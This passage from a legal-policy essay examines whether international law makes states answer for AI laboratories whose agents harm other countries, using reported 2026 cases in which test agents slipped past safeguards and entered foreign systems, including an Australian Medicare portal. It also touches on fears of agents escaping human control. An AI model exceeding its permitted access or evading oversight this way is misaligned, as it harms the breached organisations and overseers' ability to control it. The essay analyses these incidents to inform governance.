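The timing weakens Australia's position here, because most of what people now know about AI agents breaking into other people's systems became public after 18 June.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic called them, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 test sessions. This case is the most telling of the three for this purpose because the institute had allowed its agents to use the internet, so stronger barriers around the tests would not have solved the problem.

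There had been earlier signs that the public did not see. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had hacked an online coding service earlier in the year, but this became known only in September. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce traced attempted intrusions by the company's models back to May, including one at a university's digital library. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

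All of this concerns what OpenAI knew or could have known. The published timelines include no report to the US government about the Medicare portal before the email to Services Australia. Nobody in the government was monitoring OpenAI's test runs as Albania had monitored its strait, so a court could not infer the government's knowledge as the ICJ inferred Albania's in Corfu Channel.

Australia could answer that Washington had a duty to find out. A government that required its developers to report intrusions would have heard about the coding service before June. This is probably Australia's strongest argument on knowledge, though no court has yet applied that duty to software.

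That excuse no longer applies to any later incident. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more. A properly informed observer can now foresee that agents will sometimes break into foreign computers during tests. The incidents are much weaker grounds for foreseeing extinction, because an agent that searches for statistics on skin medicines is very different from one that permanently escapes human control.

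### Whether care would have prevented it

OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet improperly. Kwon told the hearing that this had let the company warn the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI introduced the monitoring within months of finding the problem, so the monitoring was probably feasible in June, and an American regulator could have required it.

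The New South Wales case also helps the United States, because the alarm shortened the delay but did not keep the agent out. If the United States had required monitoring and an agent had still got in, it would have met its duty. Its position is weak because it did not require monitoring, and after the *Alabama* arbitration it could hardly use gaps in its own laws as an excuse.

Australia's own systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Australia also did not require AI incidents to be reported. The United States would certainly have raised these gaps, because a complaining state's own standards count under Article 10.

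### Eighty-four days

By Stone's count, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to tell Australia. In between, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and heard nothing about it, though it is unclear what Altman knew. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that informing people early is better "even with partial information".

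Article 17 of the prevention articles calls for much the same thing, but only from the state of origin and only in an emergency. By August the agent had long left the portal. The United States also could not pass on information it had not received, and California's law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report an intrusion that injured nobody. The notice was late by any ordinary standard, but it is hard to name a binding rule of international law that the delay broke.

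### How Australia responded

Albanese took his complaint to Altman and raised the incident at the UN General Assembly. Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaking international law, and it did not pursue OpenAI in its own courts. The Australian Federal Police had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

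This restraint does not prove that Australia thinks the law allows what happened, since the United States is its closest ally, the damage was small, and the government wants AI companies to invest in the country. But customary law develops when states make legal claims against one another, and Australia made none, despite an admitted intrusion, a public apology and the world's attention. This is further evidence for lawyers who say that states have not accepted a duty of care over AI.

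Australia turned to domestic law. On 10 November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from an official review and announced plans for a regulator, with legislation due in 2027. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty. Another recommendation is to consider an offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. This offence would apply a standard close to the due diligence test to the developer instead of its government.

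### If the next intrusion kills people

Suppose the United States has changed nothing by 2027, when an AI agent from an American laboratory gets into the computers of several Australian hospitals during a test and shuts them down, and forty patients die.

| Question | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hospitals, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm significant? | Probably not | Yes |
| Were the consequences physical? | No | Yes for the patients, though a strict reading also requires the activity itself to be physical |
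| Did the host state know, or should it have known? | It had general warnings, but no known report of this kind of accident | Yes, from the incidents of 2026 |
| Could it have acted? | Yes, by requiring monitoring | Yes, and developers would already have shown how |
| Who had to tell Australia? | Nobody, as far as American law was concerned | Still nobody clearly, though California would require a report |

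The two weakest parts of Australia's claim would become much stronger. The United States could then argue only that the no-harm rule does not cover software, or that voluntary audits and state laws amounted to due diligence. The first argument would be awkward to make after forty deaths, and the second would be difficult after a year of repeated accidents of the same kind.

Proof might become the main obstacle. In the Medicare case, Australia knew what had happened because OpenAI told it, at a time when the company risked little more than embarrassment by admitting it. If a company faced claims for forty deaths, its lawyers would advise it to say less. Stone observes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs. A court could let Australia rely on indirect evidence, as the ICJ let Britain do in Corfu Channel, but the court would still need some sign that the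 agent came from an American laboratory.

Lowy Institute commentator Alpert notes that the Australian government had weeks to investigate the Medicare intrusion, but in an acute crisis leaders may have minutes to decide whether they are under attack. If hospitals were failing and the developer knew why, a phone call in the first hour could save patients and prevent retaliation against the wrong country, which compensation years later could not do, even if Australia won it.

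## What states without frontier developers ask for, and the means they have

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the clearest joint statement of what countries without frontier developers want. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the appeal, in which 22 leaders asked for tighter control of frontier AI. It was published on 21 September 2026. One of the 22 was Anthony Albanese, who announced the Medicare intrusion two days later.

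### The Call for Control

The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards used in testing and entered real-world systems without authorisation. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has people able to evaluate models. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

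The first signatories came from Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that a day later the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that by November the Commission and 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, had signed.

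The Call is not binding, and it does not define the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times (2026) points out. The leaders also addressed their demand for testing to the companies and did not mention host states. A company can adopt a rule for itself, but only a government can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the no-harm rule makes the host state responsible for that supervision.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Exposed states need an agency that inspects the few countries with the dangerous technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, the IAEA fully inspects the countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. Leaders from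 31 countries discussed the Call online on 28 October, and their experts will now look at possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

France, Britain and Japan did sign a second text, on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise would cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

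The policymakers among the Paris signatories also recognised a need for legal frameworks to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". An exposed state could quote this as proof that governments take cross-border harm from AI seriously, while a host state could quote it to argue that the law is not yet settled. The sentence also gives legal certainty for AI companies as a purpose, which would not be the first priority of a country worried about its hospitals.

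The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### Access as well as restraint

Three leaders raised AI at the General Assembly's yearly high-level week in 2017, and 135 did in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never before taken part in a debate about AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council at a meeting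 on AI on 23 September. The Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so exposed states could use the meeting only to voice their concerns.

Some of these governments give reasons close to the no-harm principle. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he had backed the Call because "these risks cross borders" and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He gave this as a reason to cooperate and did not accuse anyone of failing in a duty.

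Poorer countries talk about access at least as much. On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which closed with an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share pools of AI processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has proposed a fund for the same purpose, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors.

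A government can want both AI and protection from it, just as a town can want both electricity and a safe reactor. Some of the access these governments want would also make them safer. High-income countries have 500 computer emergency response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited before the summit. Without such a team, a country might never notice an intrusion like Australia's. But wanting access weakens a government's bargaining position, because it is asking for help from the same companies and countries it wants to restrain.

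Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, came closest to a no-harm claim. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. That claim is against the laboratory, whereas the no-harm rule concerns what the laboratory's government failed to do. She also said that her government needs an off switch, which she wants to be a condition of purchase. That would work for a system that Barbados had bought, but not for an agent that broke in from California.

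Polls suggest that the public is similarly divided. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025 and found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In another 2025 survey, of 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, but 57% of those in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Both surveys took place before the intrusions of 2026, and neither included a question about whether one country may endanger another. The results are more consistent with Mottley's combination of buying AI and controlling it than with a ban.

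### Has any government made a no-harm claim?

No government appears to have told the United States or China that its supervision of frontier developers breaks international law. Several governments that signed the Call could have made that argument, since Finland, Norway, Germany, Estonia and the Netherlands all support a legal duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Under Finland's reasoning, the general rule already covers AI, but its president asked for a new institution and mentioned international law only in general terms.

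This silence is weak legal evidence of what governments think, though a host state could cite it. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react can be evidence of *opinio juris* only if it lasts over time, the states were in a position to react, and the circumstances called for a reaction. Most governments learned only in the summer of 2026 that AI agents were breaking into foreign computers, and they cannot protest about a training run they don't know about.

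The *Lotus* case of 1927 supports the same caution. A French steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that states rarely prosecute foreigners for such collisions, so custom must forbid it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, replied that holding back creates a custom only if states do so because they think the law requires it. Exposed states may have held back because they want investment, fear the United States, or have not thought about it.

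So governments' silence does not show that they consider careless supervision lawful, but it does not help the exposed states either. Even if the general rule is enough, a court would find it easier to apply to AI if some governments had said that it covers AI.

The International Law Commission is studying due diligence, and governments can send it their views and comment on its work every autumn in the General Assembly's legal committee. A small country could easily use either route to state that due diligence covers AI systems able to cause serious harm abroad. The statement would accuse nobody and put no aid or trade at risk, and lawyers would cite it for years as evidence of *opinio juris*.

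### A case at the International Court of Justice

An exposed state can get a binding ruling from the ICJ only if the host state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction. States can consent to a single case, agree in a treaty that the Court will settle disputes about that treaty, or declare in advance that they accept its jurisdiction generally. The United States withdrew its general declaration in 1985, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting rebels there. The People's Republic of China has never made one. Some American commercial treaties from the 1950s, including those with Denmark and Japan, let either side go to the Court, but only over a breach of the treaty itself, and they were not written with AI laboratories in mind.

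Britain still has a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a state that has one too could in principle bring a complaint about Britain's supervision of Google DeepMind. Peru could try this, but Kenya could not, because Britain excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth. Peru could not use the case to get a judgment on American policy, since the Court refused in 1954 to decide a case whose real subject was the conduct of a state that was not a party.

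*Erga omnes* obligations, which a state owes to all other states, can give a state standing to bring a case, but they do not give a court jurisdiction, which depends on consent. In 2020 the ICJ let The Gambia pursue Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, although Gambians had suffered no harm, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in its observance. The Court had jurisdiction because both states had accepted it in the Convention. In 1995 the Court refused to hear Portugal's case about East Timor, even though the right at stake, self-determination, was owed to everyone, because deciding the case would have meant judging Indonesia, which had not consented.

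Standing is probably the smaller difficulty for AI. A state whose own population is in danger has a direct interest. It would need the *erga omnes* argument mainly if a court held that a danger shared by all countries does not injure any one of them in particular. It is uncertain whether that argument works without a shared resource like the atmosphere.

A small country has already tried to sue the states that possess a dangerous technology. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons until 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the other six ignored the invitation to take part. In 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The Marshall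 Islands had criticised the nuclear powers in general at conferences, but had not made each one aware that it was being accused of a breach. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

A government that might sue over AI should first write to the host state, say which duty it thinks that state is breaking, and ask for an answer. Signing the Call would not be enough, because it names no country and alleges no breach.

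Winning would not guarantee compliance either. In 1986 the Court ruled for Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. The Court can also order a state to suspend an activity while a case is pending, which would help if a dangerous training run were due to start next month. But it can do this only if it appears to have jurisdiction, so it could not issue such an order against the two states where it would matter most.

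### An advisory opinion

Jurisdiction is no obstacle to an advisory opinion, and Vanuatu has shown how a small state can obtain one. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific began campaigning for an ICJ opinion on climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021 and spent more than a year building a coalition and negotiating the wording of the question. On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly sent the question to the Court without a vote, with more than 130 states co-sponsoring the request. The Court answered unanimously in July 2025. The American and Chinese governments both argued their positions at the hearings, which neither could have been forced to do in an ordinary case between states. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to follow up the opinion.

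No government appears to have proposed the same for AI. If one did, the question might read:

> (a) What obligations, if any, do States have under international law to prevent artificial intelligence systems developed or used under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other States or their populations, including harm that is improbable but would be disastrous, and harm that does not arise through physical consequences?
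>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for a State that does not exercise due diligence in respect of such a risk, both before and after harm occurs?

The words "if any" let the Court answer that there are none, which would make it easier for undecided governments to vote for the request. The phrase about physical consequences requires the Court to answer the sceptics' best argument. Part (b) covers the period before harm occurs because the climate opinion was not entirely clear about this. Neither part asks how likely a catastrophe is, since judges are badly placed to estimate that. The parts also don't name a country, since naming the United States would lose votes.

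The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on "any legal question", and abstentions do not count toward the vote. In 1994 it requested the nuclear weapons opinion by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The 32 states behind the Call are well short of 78, and some of them are American allies that would hesitate. When Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion, it had agreed science and a large group of countries that were already losing land and crops. A state sponsoring a request on AI would lack both, though the UN's new scientific panel on AI may in time supply some of the agreed science.

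Speed is another problem. The climate opinion took almost 28 months from the request, so if the General Assembly asked about AI in September 2027, the same pace would bring an answer in January 2030. Amodei feared that a swarm might take over the internet within the next six to twelve months. The Court can move faster, and in 2004 it delivered its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory seven months after the request. But a question about AI would need more evidence, and asking for urgency might persuade governments that the sponsors had already made up their minds.

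An opinion could also hurt exposed states. In 1996 the Court said it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. An equally divided answer on AI would let each side claim support. If the Court held that the duty of prevention covers only physical or environmental harm, exposed states would lose an argument they can still make today. The risk is worth taking if they think that argument is gaining them nothing, which has been true so far.

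### Countermeasures

A state can also respond to a breach with countermeasures, without going to court. In the 1970s France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States considered this a breach of the two countries' aviation agreement and threatened to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted that such a response was permissible.

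The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set strict conditions on countermeasures. The injured state must first ask the responsible state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they must end when the breach does. They may not involve force or violate basic human rights, so a government that feared a training run could not bomb the data centre as a countermeasure.

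Suppose Kenya concluded that the United States was failing to supervise its AI laboratories and stopped protecting American software copyrights in response. If an international tribunal later found that the no-harm rule does not cover AI, Kenya would be the only state that had broken the law. A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, which is very high while the underlying rule is in dispute. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because no one knows how to weigh the loss of copyright protection against a small chance of disaster.

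Small countries also lack the economic weight to make such measures effective. After the United States blocked online gambling services from Antigua and Barbuda in breach of its trade commitments, arbitrators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) decided in 2007 that Antigua could suspend protection of American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. The WTO formally authorised this in 2013, but Antigua did not use the power, and the United States did not open its market.

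### Joint conditions on market access

Market access is the most promising means exposed states have, because a state that has not promised to buy a product can refuse it, or set conditions on its sale, without proving that anyone broke the law. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union set such conditions together, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A developer would have to accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits before it could sell to any of them. Emmanuel Macron similarly argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris declaration before getting market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

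A developer will comply if doing so costs less than losing the customers. The comparison below assumes a company with sales of $50 billion a year and ignores what it would save by serving fewer people. The first cost is OpenAI's $500,000 a day for searching its records, and the others are invented.

| What the coalition demands | Yearly cost to the developer | Share of its sales the coalition must account for |
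|---|---|---|
| A continuous search of its records for intrusions | $0.18 billion | 0.4% |
| Outside audits and testing of every model | $1 billion | 2% |
| A six-month delay to each new model | $15 billion | 30% |
| An end to frontier training | $40 billion | 80% |

A fairly small group of countries could therefore obtain audits, but hardly any realistic coalition could obtain a halt. This is consistent with the no-harm rule, which mostly requires precautions, though it will disappoint anyone who thinks no known precaution would be enough.

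The condition would have to cover the company as well as its products. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so a rule about models on sale in Australia would not have applied to it. A coalition could require any developer that sells in its markets to let auditors see its internal tests too.

Trade law sometimes lets a state make market access depend on how a foreign producer works abroad, as long as the state treats everyone alike. The United States once banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles, and several Asian countries challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated with some countries and not with others. The Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States changed how it applied it. Under the same rule, a coalition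 of states that demanded audits from OpenAI would have to demand them from Mistral too.

The political risks are larger than the legal ones. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A government that shut out the best models would also deny them to its own firms and hospitals, while a neighbour outside the coalition would keep them. Any such scheme would also have a gap for open-weight models, which people can download whether or not the developer has permission to sell.

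The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered there to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks governments should use laws like this one now, because a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would add prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that enforcement would be faster than a treaty, but it would mainly help Europeans. Barbados's market is too small to give it leverage over developers, so it would need a place in the coalition.

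A few exposed states also control supplies that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory used with those chips. These governments could in theory attach safety conditions to exports. The Netherlands has already restricted ASML's sales to China, but it did so under American pressure, which suggests that it would struggle to take a similar step against the United States.

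### Payment after the harm

Mottley's question about the bank has a fairly good answer in principle. In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles on sharing the loss from hazardous activities. Under these, each state should ensure that foreign victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, make the operator liable without proof of fault, and require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. If that is not enough, the state should make sure more money is available. The bank would not have to show that the laboratory was careless. But the principles are not binding, and they cover the same kinds of activity as the prevention articles, so the dispute over physical consequences arises here too.

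States have accepted a far stricter rule for spacecraft. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by an object that it launches, or that a private company launches from its territory, however careful the state was. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and cleanup, and claimed about six million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million, without admitting liability.

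The settlement helps a country in Australia's position more than Trail Smelter does. Nobody had been hurt, and nearly all of Canada's loss was the cost of dealing with the debris, which resembles the cost of the time officials spend on an intrusion. But because the two governments settled, no tribunal decided whether such costs count as damage.

When governments agreed on the Convention, two countries carried out most space launches, and every country lay under the flight paths. Both launching countries accepted liability without fault, and China joined in 1988. The United States and China therefore cannot argue that no sensible state would promise to pay for accidents by its private companies. They could argue, however, that falling satellites are rare, easy to trace and limited in the damage they do, whereas the bill for an AI accident might have no limit.

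Tran's proposal for a shared fund deals with part of that difficulty. Developers, and perhaps host states, would pay in beforehand, and victims could claim without suing anyone. Oil spill compensation funds already work this way, with money from companies that receive oil by sea, and an AI fund could charge developers according to the computing power they use. A fund of $10 billion could easily pay the families of forty hospital patients, but it could not cover the cost of a pandemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, and $10 billion is 0.07% of that.

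No fund or company could pay compensation after human extinction, so the expected payment for causing it is zero. For smaller disasters, the prospect of paying can make people more careful, but this deterrent weakens once the damage exceeds what the company responsible can pay, which happens well short of extinction. Suppose a company worth one trillion dollars runs a 1% risk of causing 100 trillion dollars in damage. The expected damage is one trillion dollars, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most 1% of one trillion, or ten billion. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore lead it to spend at most ten billion dollars on prevention, a hundredth of the expected damage.

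In 2024 the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while there were still people alive to compensate. Exposed states could ask for the same rule in a liability treaty. However, a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, and developers and victims would disagree about that as widely as experts do today.

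A government that fears extinction from AGI can ask in advance for an inspection, a warning, a delay or an order to stop. Each requires the host state to cooperate, willingly or under enough pressure.
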